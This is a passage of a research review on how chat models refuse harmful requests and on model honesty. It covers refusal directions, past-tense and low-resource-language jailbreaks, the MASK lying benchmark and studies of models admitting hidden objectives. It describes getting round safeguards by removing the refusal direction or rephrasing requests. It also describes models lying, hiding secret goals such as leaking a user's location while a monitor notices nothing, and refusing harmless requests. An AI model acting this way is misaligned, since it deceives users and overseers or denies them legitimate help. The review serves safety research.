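The first word of a model's response depends on its activations at the end of the prompt. In a chat model, the prompt ends with a few template tokens, fixed markers that close the user's turn and open the assistant's. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for refusal at these tokens in 13 open chat models. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model and, as with the truth direction, subtracted the average harmless activation from the average harmful one: $r_i^{(l)} = \mu_{i,\text{harmful}}^{(l)} - \mu_{i,\text{harmless}}^{(l)}$. Each combination of template position $i$ and layer $l$ gives one candidate direction. They kept the candidate that best switched refusal on and off for a separate set of prompts while changing little else.

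Removing this direction from the activations throughout the model made all 13 models refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful". The direction came from one set of harmful requests but also controlled refusal of others, which is good evidence that these refusals share a cause.

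Removing the refusal direction did not always stop models from refusing. With the direction edited out of its weights, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of requests on one benchmark, but to only 22.6% when it also had its default system prompt, a standing instruction that contains safety guidelines. The edit also had side effects, since a direction found by averaging can represent more than refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) found that removing the direction lowered Gemma 2 9B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, from 61.1 to 52.8.

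Wollschläger and colleagues used gradient descent instead of averaging to find directions that turn refusal on when added and off when removed, with little effect on harmless prompts. In every model tested, they found cones of up to five dimensions. A cone contains every direction that can be made by adding positive amounts of a set of perpendicular directions, one for each dimension. Directions sampled from these cones also controlled refusal, though less reliably as the cones gained dimensions.

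Perpendicular directions might still belong to one mechanism, because later layers can mix them. Removing one such direction did weaken the other in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore searched for directions that could be removed without changing each other's strength in any layer, and found several that still affected refusal. Removing a few of these together from Gemma 2 2B had more effect than removing one. This suggests that refusal involves more than one mechanism, although the search used the same target answers each time and could miss mechanisms that lead to other kinds of answer.

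Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, also examined refusals unrelated to safety, such as when a request lacks essential information or would require a body. They compared the refusal directions for 11 sets of prompts that a model should decline or tends to decline. The directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means identical, 0 perpendicular). Adding any of them nonetheless had almost the same effect on how often the model refused, for both harmful and harmless prompts. The choice of direction mainly changed the form of the refusal, for example whether the model cited a policy or asked for missing details.

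Removing directions showed a difference that had not appeared when they were added. Without the safety direction, safety refusals nearly disappeared, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the prompts in the other categories. A single direction therefore does not explain refusal in general, though one direction controls much of the refusal of harmful requests.

### Recognising harm without refusing

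Arditi and colleagues averaged two groups of prompts, one harmful and one harmless. The models usually refused the harmful group, so the resulting direction could represent harm, refusal or a mixture. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separated harm from refusal by examining the model's mistakes, which were harmful requests it accepted and harmless ones it refused.

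One study compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the chat template that follows it. At the end of the instruction, activations for harmful requests that the model went on to accept resembled those for other harmful requests. A few tokens later, at the end of the template, they resembled those for harmless requests that the model accepted. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the reverse pattern. Deleting the template tokens after the instruction also made models refuse much less, so the decision to refuse seems to form partly at those tokens.

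The difference in a model's activations between harmful and harmless requests, measured at the end of the instruction, gives a harmfulness direction. Zhao and colleagues report that its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so the researchers needed a test in which the two would have opposite effects. They asked models whether a request, such as one for a cake recipe, could cause harm, and allowed only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

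A reader of their post on the forum LessWrong objected that "No" answers the question rather than declining it. Zhao and colleagues replied that the refusal direction may work by directly eliciting words that express refusal, including "No". This weakens half of the test. If the direction pushes the model towards "No" regardless of how it judges the cake, the unchanged answer cannot show that the model's judgement stayed the same. The other half is stronger evidence, because a general push towards refusing would not produce "Certainly".

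The separation also varies by layer. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *HARC* that the two directions in Llama 3.1 8B were most similar around layer 12 and nearly perpendicular by layer 27. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) describes a similar sequence in a multilingual model. The model detects harm in its middle layers, using a representation shared by English and several Indian languages, and produces the refusal in its late layers.

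Jailbreaks can interfere with either the harm signal or the refusal signal. In tests by Chua and colleagues, a jailbreak that gives the model a persona suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal in place. Another jailbreak, which rewrites the request, suppressed the harm signal. This second jailbreak succeeded even though the refusal direction was active, which a simple chain from harm to refusal doesn't explain. In both cases, the harm signal was strong once the model had begun to write the harmful answer.

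Zhang and colleagues tested how long the signal lasts. They stopped models partway through a harmful answer, inserted the template tokens that normally open the assistant's turn, and trained a probe on the activations at those tokens. The probe distinguished harmful from harmless conversations with over 99.5% accuracy, and it still detected nearly all harmful answers after 2,500 tokens. A probe trained on the activations at the last word the model had written did worse.

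The inserted tokens also changed behaviour without any further training. Claude Sonnet 4 went back to refusing over 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens of harmful text. A DeepSeek model often failed to refuse after the same insertion, although the probe still detected the harm almost every time.

### A thin layer or a weak connection

These findings suggest two accounts of refusal, which can both be true. In the first, refusal is a thin layer over a model that would otherwise help with anything. In the second, the model recognises harm well, but training has only weakly connected that recognition to what it writes. The two accounts have different practical consequences. If the model already recognises harm well, developers need to strengthen the connection, and teaching the model more about harm would help less.

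The inserted template tokens are the best evidence that the model's recognition of harm is weakly connected to its output. The tokens gave the model no new information about harm, yet it began refusing again. But they also returned it to the start of a turn, where it had learned to refuse, now with a long harmful text to react to. Its recognition of harm can therefore affect the output, but mainly at the start of a turn, as Qi and colleagues had identified.

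*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models with access to tools retain substantial information about harm but turn it into refusal less robustly. Much of the change appears as soon as a tool is available, before anyone tells the model to use it.

Chua and colleagues tried to repair the connection with a fine-tuning method called HARC, which strengthens the harm and refusal signals together on harmful requests and in harmful answers, and weakens both on harmless ones. It cut the average success rate of jailbreaks by a factor of 4.67 in Llama 3.1 8B and 4.75 in Qwen 2.5 7B, without making the models refuse more harmless requests. This is consistent with a weak connection between the two signals, but it does not show that strengthening the connection caused the improvement. The training objective raises each signal separately, with no term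 that makes one depend on the other, and it includes ordinary refusal examples, so better recognition of harm could account for some of the gain.

Probes may also overstate how much a model understands about harm. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the last token of the instruction explained the readings along the harmfulness direction in 71 of 75 training runs, so a reading at that position can partly reflect how a sentence ends. Zhang and colleagues' probe avoids this problem by reading the same inserted tokens every time, but a long harmful answer is much easier to recognise than a short request with a hidden purpose.

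Even when a model recognises harm well, its refusals may use little of what it recognises. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) tested this in OLMo, an open model. The model's answers to questions of moral judgement drew on a broad set of dimensions in its activations, while refusal depended on a single harm signal. Strengthening the link between that signal and refusal would not make refusal depend on everything the model can work out about a situation.

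The evidence suggests that models recognise openly harmful requests well, but that this recognition is only weakly connected to refusal. The evidence is less clear for requests that hide their purpose, because the model's internal signal of harm can fail before it starts to answer.

### Moving the decision away from the first words

Developers can also train a model to decide whether to comply before it starts the reply. In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (October 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B to write a short assessment of what the user wants, then an explicit decision to comply or refuse, and then the reply. One version used reinforcement learning to reward the model when its decision was right for a conversation known to be harmful or harmless and a reply followed. In the harmful conversations, the user's purpose was spread over several messages, so the last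 message could look innocent by itself.

After training, the average share of safe replies across five safety benchmarks rose from 59.9% to 90.4% in Llama and from 46.1% to 93.4% in Qwen. Prompting the models to use the format without training them raised the share only to 66.3% in Llama and 71.8% in Qwen. Llama also refused more harmless prompts after training, with refusals on one test rising from 10.0% to 20.4%.

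Ma and colleagues measured the token-by-token divergence between the trained models and the same models using the format without training. The divergence was spread across the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded during the reply. It reflects only what the new training added, because both sets of models had already received ordinary safety training. Qi and colleagues, by contrast, had compared aligned models with base models.

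The explicit decision mattered most. In a version trained with an outside judge, removing the decision line made Llama less safe than the original model against human-written attacks, even though it still wrote an assessment. Removing the assessment did less damage. Overwriting the decision could make the reply safer or less safe, so the reply still depends on a short piece of text near the start, but the model can now consider the conversation before writing that text.

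*SAVeR²* (November 2026) reports a change that extends further into the response. Its method trains models to reason about safety. On safety prompts, the trained model's divergence from the starting model stays high through both the reasoning and the final answer, while on general prompts it stays low. The training clearly affects more than the opening, but divergence cannot show whether the later changes would stop a harmful answer already under way. A model that had only learned a new style for long refusals would also diverge from its starting version throughout its response.

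## How refusal holds up when tense or language changes

Putting a harmful request in the past tense or translating it often led models from 2024 and 2025 to give harmful answers. A model that refuses because it recognises harm should refuse these versions too. The translation studies also examined activations, which give some evidence of whether the models failed to detect the harm or detected it and answered anyway.

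### Requests in the past tense

In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) took 100 harmful requests in ten categories and had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite each one as a question about the past. A request for help with a burglary, for example, might become a question about how burglars used to work. They tried 20 rewrites of each request and counted the attack as successful if GPT-4, acting as judge, found at least one answer harmful. They then repeated the experiment with the future tense.

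| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |

With a single rewrite per request, the rate for GPT-4o was 57%, so repeated attempts explain only part of the rise. When judged by the stricter Llama 3 70B, the 20-attempt rate was 65%. These models are now old, and the results show how well refusal training generalised in 2024.

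A question about the past is not an exact paraphrase of the original request, since a historian might ask it and a general account would be a reasonable answer. But the judge compared each answer with that request, so a success means the model supplied roughly what was originally requested.

The future tense changes the grammar about as much as the past tense does, yet it worked less well on every model. Andriushchenko and Flammarion offer two explanations. The training data may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, which would mean that refusal is a shallow mapping tied to the forms seen in training. Or models may treat questions about history as more innocent than questions about plans, which would be a poor judgement about meaning. Their results give some support to both. Past-tense questions worked almost every time on hacking and fraud but less often on harassment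 and sexual content, where certain words may be enough to trigger a refusal. In support of the second explanation, summaries of their reasoning show that OpenAI's o1 models often acknowledged that a question might be harmful, then answered because it was about the past. Those answers also tended to be less specific than the ones from other models.

### What the past-tense repair teaches

Andriushchenko and Flammarion repaired the failure in GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on 394 past-tense rewrites of 50 requests, each paired with the same one-sentence refusal. They mixed these with ordinary conversations and tested the model on the other 50 requests. When refusals made up 2% of the mix, the success rate of past-tense questions fell from 74% to 24%. At 5%, it fell to zero. The model also refused more harmless requests on similar topics, from 3% before the repair to 6% after the 2% mix, 22%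 after the 5% mix and 61% after a 30% mix.

The test requests were new to the model, so it had learned more than a list of forbidden questions. It may still have learned only to refuse past-tense questions about dangerous topics. After the repair, the researchers tested the present and past tenses but not the future. If refusals had also increased there, that would have been evidence that the model had learned to disregard tense. Harmless questions about the past would have helped show whether it was refusing too much. The rise in mistaken refusals fits a crude rule about topics, but training on many refusal examples could also make a model more cautious in general, and the experiment doesn't settle which explanation is right.

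Tests that use kinds of attack absent from training give better evidence of a general tendency to refuse than the past-tense repair does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on a fixed set of jailbreaks, half of which came from an attacker model that had produced no training data. Astra refused at high rates on these tests. It also did better than earlier models against attackers that adapted over several messages and differed considerably from those used in training. Different attackers may still rely on some of the same tricks, however.

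Andriushchenko and Flammarion expected refusal to hold up better under translation than under a change of tense. They suggested that models represent a sentence and its translation similarly but represent past and present tense differently, though they did not examine activations to check. They based the claim about languages partly on experiments by Li, Yong and Bach that measured toxic wording, but refusal turned out to carry across languages much less evenly than the avoidance of toxic wording did.

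### One refusal direction in fourteen languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built PolyRefuse, a set of harmful and harmless prompts machine-translated from English into 13 other languages. They gave three models 572 harmful prompts in each language, translated the answers back into English, and used a classifier to judge whether the model had refused. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of the prompts in English and 82.9% in Yoruba, which has about 47 million speakers but little training text. Its rates in most other languages were far closer to English, such as 3.5% in German and 10.0% in Thai, though it complied with 29.2% in Korean.

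The researchers then computed a refusal direction from English prompts, using Arditi and colleagues' difference between group averages, and removed it while the models answered in other languages. Compliance rose sharply in every language. Even in Yoruba, where Gemma 2 9B already complied with 57% of harmful prompts, compliance rose to 87%. Removing directions computed from German, Chinese and Thai prompts had much the same effect. Adding the English direction reduced Gemma's compliance to zero in most languages, but only to 28% in Yoruba. The directions from different languages were also nearly parallel, with high cosine similarity at the layer and token where each worked best.

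So a model that fails to refuse in Korean usually has a working refusal mechanism, which it shares with English. Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to an earlier problem, that activations for harmful and harmless prompts are harder to tell apart outside English. They measured this with the silhouette score, which for each prompt is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where $a$ is the average distance from the prompt's activation to others in its own group, harmful or harmless, and $b$ is the average distance to the other group. If a harmful prompt lies at an average distance of 2 from other harmful prompts and 4 from harmless ones, its score is 0.5. If the groups overlap completely, scores are near zero. The table gives the average score next to the share of harmful prompts that each model complied with.

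| Language | Llama 3.1 8B: complied | Llama 3.1 8B: separation | Gemma 2 9B: complied | Gemma 2 9B: separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 0.50 | 0.4% | 0.31 |
| German | 3.5% | 0.22 | 1.4% | 0.29 |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 0.23 | 3.1% | 0.28 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 0.24 | 4.5% | 0.28 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.32 | 56.6% | 0.23 |

Gemma complied more often when the separation was worse. But Llama complied with more than twenty times as many prompts in Yoruba as in German, even though its groups were better separated in Yoruba. Qwen 2.5 7B shows the same mismatch. Poor separation, at least as this score measures it, therefore can't be the whole explanation.

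A more direct experiment supports part of the account. Prompts that got past refusal had activations between those of the harmful and harmless groups. When the researchers shifted these activations towards those of harmful prompts the model had refused, the model refused nearly all the prompts that had got past it.

### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in PolyRefuse, so its results might have been specific to Yoruba. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added three more languages and repeated the experiments on Qwen 2.5 14B.

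| Language | Complied | Separation | Complied after adding the English direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 | not reported |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 | 1% |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 | not reported |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 | 41% |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 | 43% |

Here separation tracks compliance fairly well. Adding the English direction almost eliminated compliance in Belarusian but only about halved it in Bashkir and Tajik.

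Removing a direction is harder to interpret when the model already complies with most requests, because compliance has little room to rise. Ivanova therefore divides the change by the room available:

$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{post}} - c_{\text{base}}}{1 - c_{\text{base}}}$$

Removing the English direction raised compliance in Bashkir from 0.879 to 0.977, so refusals fell from about 69 to about 13 of the 572 prompts. $\Delta$, the fraction of refusals eliminated, is therefore about 0.81 (an increase of 0.098 out of a possible 0.121). This estimate is imprecise because the model refused so few prompts to begin with. The reported 95% interval for compliance after removal is 0.965 to 0.988, which corresponds to a $\Delta$ between about 0.71 and 0.90 if the starting rate is taken as exact.

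The English direction thus controls most of what refusal there is in Bashkir. Removing the Bashkir direction, however, raised compliance in English only from 4.9% to 5.9%, and lowered compliance in Bashkir itself to 72.2% ($\Delta$ = −1.30). The Bashkir and Tajik directions were far from parallel to the English one at the layer she used, although they resembled it more at other layers. These results limit the claim that the direction is universal. A likely reason for them is that the model hardly ever refuses in Bashkir, which leaves little refusal for the averaging method to detect.

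These compliance rates need some care because Ivanova counts every answer that is not a refusal as compliance, even one that misunderstands the question. The automated tests in Nawal and colleagues' work had the opposite bias because they counted such answers as harmless. In Belarusian, the compliance rate was 24%, but the rate of harmful answers was 16%. The gap may be wider in Bashkir and Tajik, which the model probably understands less well. Ivanova checked the translations through her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and was least confident in the Bashkir.

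### A harm signal too weak to trigger refusal

There is good evidence that languages share a refusal mechanism in the middle layers of these models. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, dispute the simplest explanation for why refusal still fails in some languages, which is that the models don't detect the harm that should trigger it. They extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and grouped them by their share of Common Crawl. Across the three models Wang and colleagues had tested, refusal of harmful prompts averaged 87.9% in high-resource languages, 78.9% in the middle group and 43.9% in low-resource languages such as Swahili, Amharic and Khmer.

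A direction was computed from harmful and harmless prompts in the ten high-resource languages, and prompts in the other languages were scored along it. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one at least 85% of the time, even where the model seldom refused. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower overall. Suppose a model refuses anything that scores above 5. If harmful prompts score about 8 in English and 4 in Swahili, while harmless ones score about 2 and 1, the score separates harmful from harmless prompts in both languages, but the model refuses the harmful ones only in English.

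This may also explain some of the odd silhouette scores. These scores depend on distances between activations, so differences unrelated to harm can make two groups look mixed even when one direction separates them well.

If the signal is present but too low, recalibrating it should help. Aziz and colleagues trained a small classifier on the activations and set its threshold using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each target language. They then added the direction when the classifier labelled a prompt harmful and removed it when the classifier labelled a prompt harmless. Average refusal of harmful prompts in the six low-resource languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusal of harmless prompts rose from 9.8% to 12.7%.

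The models still answered some harmful prompts, and the reasons differed by model. In Gemma, the classifier had wrongly labelled 93.7% of these prompts harmless, and Aziz and colleagues conclude that a better-calibrated threshold would fix most of these failures. In Qwen, the classifier had correctly labelled 67.8% of them harmful, and the model answered despite the added direction, so a better threshold would not fix most of Qwen's failures.

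Recognition may be worse than these scores suggest, for two reasons. First, Aziz and colleagues took their "harmfulness direction" from the final token, where Zhao and colleagues had found that activations reflect refusal more than harm. Second, the harmless prompts in PolyRefuse are everyday instructions, which a model could tell from harmful ones by topic alone. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) reports that when harmless prompts are hard to distinguish from harmful ones, representations of harm do get worse as a language's resources decline.

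*Decided Upstream, Written Late* used a stricter comparison, pairing each harmful prompt with a similar harmless one. In Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and Indian languages, the harm directions for English and five Indian languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.90. But in English, the difference between the average harmful and harmless activations was about 50% to 70% larger, and a probe was about 7 percentage points more accurate. Adding the harm direction at every step of the answer made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had previously accepted in Indian languages, and only 4% of the harmless ones. Adding a random direction of the same strength produced refusals about 13% of the time.

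The last stage of refusal was much less shared across languages. Sarvam-30B sends each token through a few of its 128 experts, which are separate blocks of parameters. In a middle layer, five to seven of the ten experts most strongly associated with harm in English were also in the top ten for each Indian language. In the final layer, the overlap was zero to two. The researchers suggest this may be why refusal can fail in one language alone, but they have not shown that it causes the failures.

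Together, these studies suggest that the models usually detect some harm and that a shared mechanism can turn that signal into refusal. In low-resource languages, however, the signal is often too weak to trigger the mechanism. Refusal therefore has a largely shared cause across languages but poor stability.

### Refusal across languages in current models

Developers publish too little about this, given the size of the earlier gap. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, covers harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of them without a system prompt, and to 99.53% with the instructions used on Anthropic's consumer site. Both figures pool all seven languages, so the model could have done much worse in one language than the average suggests. For example, if the languages had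 equal weight and six scored 97%, an average of 94.67% would put the seventh at about 81%.

A difference that large is unlikely. *Section 8*, an outside summary of the system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model gave harmless responses 97.84% of the time, with minimal differences between the same seven languages. Little of the gap seems to remain in Anthropic's models in these languages. But the small models tested by Aziz and colleagues had also lost relatively little in languages like these, and most of their failures came in languages with far less text. Anthropic's seven languages include none like Yoruba, Tajik or Bashkir. OpenAI reports its main safety results for GPT-6 Astra by type of harm, so they don't help estimate the gap.

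Research on other recent models suggests that the gap has narrowed unevenly. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* reports that Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from 2025, complied with 7% of harmful prompts in English and an average of 28% in Indian languages. Nawal and colleagues found that larger and closed models identified the goal of a harmful request 60.1% to 94.7% of the time in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole, far more often than small models did. These models are therefore much less likely to seem safe only because they misunderstood the request, but it is still unclear how often current frontier models refuse harmful requests in the least-resourced languages.

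## Honesty: what transfers and how models represent lying

Honesty covers several behaviours, and a model can have one without the others. Suppose a landlord uses a model to answer tenants' questions about a building whose lift has just failed its safety inspection. The model is accurate if it believes the lift failed. If it hasn't been given the inspection report, it should say that it doesn't know the result. If the landlord tells it to keep the tenants calm, it should still not tell them that the lift passed. If it does, and a tenant later asks whether that was true, it should admit that it wasn't.

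Most research on how honesty transfers concerns lying under pressure and admitting it afterwards. Training a model to admit small mistakes can make it admit much more serious deception, but only when the training data meet conditions that researchers don't fully understand.

### Accuracy without honesty

Developers often present tests of accuracy as tests of honesty. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates the two. It defines a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief and that the model makes to get someone to accept the statement as true. It counts an answer as the model's belief if the model gives it consistently when nothing in the prompt encourages a false answer.

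The benchmark has 1,500 examples. Each contains a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, and a prompt that makes the truth inconvenient, for instance by asking for a press statement. After the model responded, the researchers asked it about the same fact three times in neutral terms, with two more indirect questions if the answer was yes or no. Another model extracted the position taken in each response, and a program compared the positions. On 150 hand-labelled examples, the results matched the human labels 86.4% of the time.

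Many of the 30 models lied often. Among the ten that Ren and colleagues list, lying rates ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. None of the leading models was openly honest in more than 46% of cases. These models date from early 2025 or earlier, and *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* notes that few newer models have reported results, so the rates are a poor guide to current models.

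Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but had lower honesty scores (−0.60). The second correlation may overstate how much more inclined larger models are to lie. The honesty score is the share of examples on which the model did not lie, and a model cannot lie about a fact if it has no consistent belief about it. For example, a small model that has beliefs about half of the facts and lies about 60% of those would score 70%. A larger model that has beliefs about 90% of the facts and lies about half of those would score 55%, even though it is less likely to lie when it has a belief. The data therefore show that honesty did not increase with ability, but they are weaker evidence that larger models are more inclined to lie.

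MASK records the cases where a model has no belief but doesn't test whether the model admits its ignorance. Ordinary training can discourage such admissions because, as OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) points out, some datasets reward a confident guess more than an honest statement of uncertainty. On a question with four options, a guess is right a quarter of the time, while "I don't know" may score nothing. A model trained this way can learn to bluff without ever stating something it believes to be false. The main experiments on the transfer of honesty do not isolate this behaviour, so there is little evidence about how deep it goes.

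### Whether honest answers are stable

If honesty is a disposition, a model should stay honest when the wording changes. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) tested this with dilemmas in which being honest means losing something. In one, a manager praises the user for a colleague's analysis, and the user would lose a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000 by correcting the manager. The model has to recommend either honesty or deception. Six open models of 4 to 30 billion parameters preferred the honest option about 80% of the time when they had to answer immediately. They preferred it more often after reasoning about the dilemma, and longer reasoning generally increased this preference.

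The researchers then paraphrased the dilemmas, sampled new answers to the same prompt, and added random noise to the activations. Each change reversed deceptive recommendations more often than honest ones. Yuan and colleagues conclude that deception occupies smaller, less stable regions of activation space, so almost any disturbance tends to move a model back towards honesty.

Part of this asymmetry may arise simply because honesty was the more common answer. If a model had an 80% chance of recommending honesty each time, regardless of its previous answer, a second sample would reverse 80% of its deceptive answers and 20% of its honest ones. Stronger evidence comes from equal numbers of reasoning texts in which the model moved from honesty to deception and from deception to honesty. The researchers asked for a decision after every sentence and found that the model stayed with deception for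 fewer sentences at a time than with honesty, even when it ended up recommending deception.

The reasoning often did not show that deception would follow. When another model read it with the conclusion removed, that model correctly identified 97% of the texts that ended in honesty but only 53% of those that ended in deception. Many read like balanced lists of pros and cons.

These results concern advice about what someone else should say. A model that reliably tells an employee to credit her colleague might still mislead a customer when its own instructions call for it, as many models did on MASK.

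### Owning up to a hidden instruction

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to admit errors on school-level questions and then tested whether it would admit to having a hidden goal. Their method, self-report fine-tuning, used 385 questions, each in two short conversations. In one, the model answered correctly and, when the user asked whether the answer was true, confirmed it. In the other, it answered incorrectly and then admitted that the answer was false. None of the 770 conversations involved a hidden goal. The training covered both of the model's replies in each conversation, so the model learned to give wrong answers as well as to admit them.

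In the tests, the researchers gave the model a task lasting 20 to 150 turns and a system prompt that set a secret objective and told the model not to disclose it. In one task, it booked travel for conference visitors while secretly choosing only American Airlines flights, despite their much higher price. In another, it planned a day trip while sharing the user's location with an outside email address. In the other two, it tutored a student while trying to obtain the student's email address or send a suspicious link. The researchers then questioned the model about its objectives.

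They measured detection with the F1 score, which combines precision $P$, the share of admissions that were true, and recall $R$, the share of hidden objectives that the model admitted to having:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The trained model averaged 0.98 across the four tasks. A model would get that score by admitting to 96 of 100 hidden objectives and making no false admissions. The untrained model scored 0 because it denied having a hidden objective every time.

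Li and colleagues also divided each objective into three details and counted a detail as recovered if it came up in at least half of ten interrogations. The trained model revealed 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task, and the untrained model revealed none. Giving the model an innocent cover story to use instead made no difference on three of the four tasks.

The trained model was less forthcoming when the questions were about harm. This may be partly because some of the objectives, such as booking overpriced flights, are not obviously harmful. Li and colleagues also suspect that earlier training had made the model more reluctant to call itself "harmful" or "unsafe" than non-compliant. The model also denied its objective more often when an interrogation began with open-ended questions. This sensitivity to how questions are asked suggests that its tendency to admit its objectives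 was not fully general.

The training also did not stop the deception. The model completed its hidden objectives about as often as before, and an automated monitor found its behaviour no more suspicious. A model can therefore learn to admit to deceiving people without learning to stop.

Two features of the tests made it easier for the model to admit its secret objective. The objective was still in its prompt, so the model only had to disclose something it could read, not recognise a goal it had acquired in training. Disclosure also meant disobeying an instruction to keep quiet, and in a separate test the training lowered the model's obedience to system instructions that conflicted with the user's, from 72% to 61%. Li and colleagues doubt that this was the main reason for the admissions, but acknowledge that their tests don't separate honesty from disobedience. The starting point also matters,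 since Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 disclosed up to 40% of the details under the same instructions without any such training.

### Why the small admissions transferred

When Li and colleagues trained only the second reply, with the wrong answer supplied as context, most of the effect disappeared. Detection fell sharply on two tasks, and the model revealed no details on any of them. GPT-4.1 already admits an error like this when nothing discourages it, so the training had little dishonesty to correct. Training the model to give wrong answers seems to have created some dishonesty. When the researchers trained only the wrong answers, the accuracy of the model's admissions fell from 99% to 72% (chance is 50%).

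Li and colleagues also tested whether transfer to hidden objectives depends on the model's admissions matching the facts or its beliefs. They chose very difficult questions that the model always got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer. They trained one version to call that answer false, which is correct, and another to call it true, which is what the model believed. The version trained on the facts lost most of the transfer, while the version trained on the model's beliefs kept much of it. The model had apparently learned to report what it believed, which is closer to an abstract disposition than learning to say "No, my previous response was false".

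The training taught the model to admit wrong answers, but also to give them well beyond its training questions. The original tests mostly missed this problem. Li and colleagues found no significant loss on three difficult ability benchmarks. But when *Off policy honesty training generalizes better than on* (Chaurasia, Tan and Li, 2026) tested the trained model on simple factual questions that GPT-4.1 had answered correctly, the model got 43% of them wrong.

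Chaurasia and colleagues tried to avoid this by training the model to admit mistakes that it makes naturally. They sampled GPT-4.1 ten times on each of a set of multiple-choice questions and compared wrong answers it gave with wrong answers it never gave. In the version without answer options, the model trained on its own mistakes got 11% of the factual questions wrong, close to the untrained model's 9%, while the model trained on wrong answers it never gave got 48% wrong.

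However, the milder training transferred poorly. In one test, the prompt told the model to defend an answer and conceal any mistake. A model trained on wrong answers it would never have given confessed 48 percentage points more often when the answer was wrong than when it was right. For a model trained on its own mistakes, the difference was 5 points, the same as for the untrained model. The gap between the two kinds of training was even larger on the tutoring tasks with hidden objectives.

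The experiment on beliefs suggests an explanation. If a model believes its own mistakes, disowning them contradicts its beliefs, so it gets no practice at reporting what it believes. But Chaurasia and colleagues found little support for this, because training on mistakes the model made in 13% of its samples transferred as badly as training on mistakes it made in 65%. That comparison was small and used a single test, and all the results come from GPT-4.1, mostly from one training run per version. Training a model to report honestly on itself can therefore carry over to very different situations, but changing where the wrong answers come from can remove most of that transfer, and nobody has established why.

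### Dishonesty that training put there

In the tutoring and travel tasks, the prompt told the model to hide something. Making a model honest is harder when earlier training has taught it to lie. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025) describes a November 2025 study in which Anthropic researchers examined 32 models deliberately made dishonest. The summary *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models* reports that fine-tuning on generic honesty data raised the rate of honest answers from 27% to 65% across five settings. The models could also recognise many of their own lies when asked separately, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.88. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher for dishonesty than a randomly chosen honest statement, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

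Lies that researchers install for an experiment may be unusually easy to correct. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, therefore studied Chinese open models whose developers had trained them to censor political topics. Alibaba's Qwen3 models often make false claims about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs, but they occasionally answer correctly, which suggests that they know the facts. From 960 questions, the researchers selected the 100 that Qwen3 32B answered least accurately and kept 90 for the test. They scored the answers against more than 1,500 facts.

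The most reliable ways to get truthful answers included training the model to be honest on unrelated topics, showing it truthful answers to other questions, and having it continue ordinary text outside its chat format. The success of the last method suggests that the censorship depends partly on the chat format, as a shallow mapping would, whereas the honesty training carried over from one subject to another. The strongest methods also worked on larger models such as DeepSeek-R1, but no method removed all the falsehoods.

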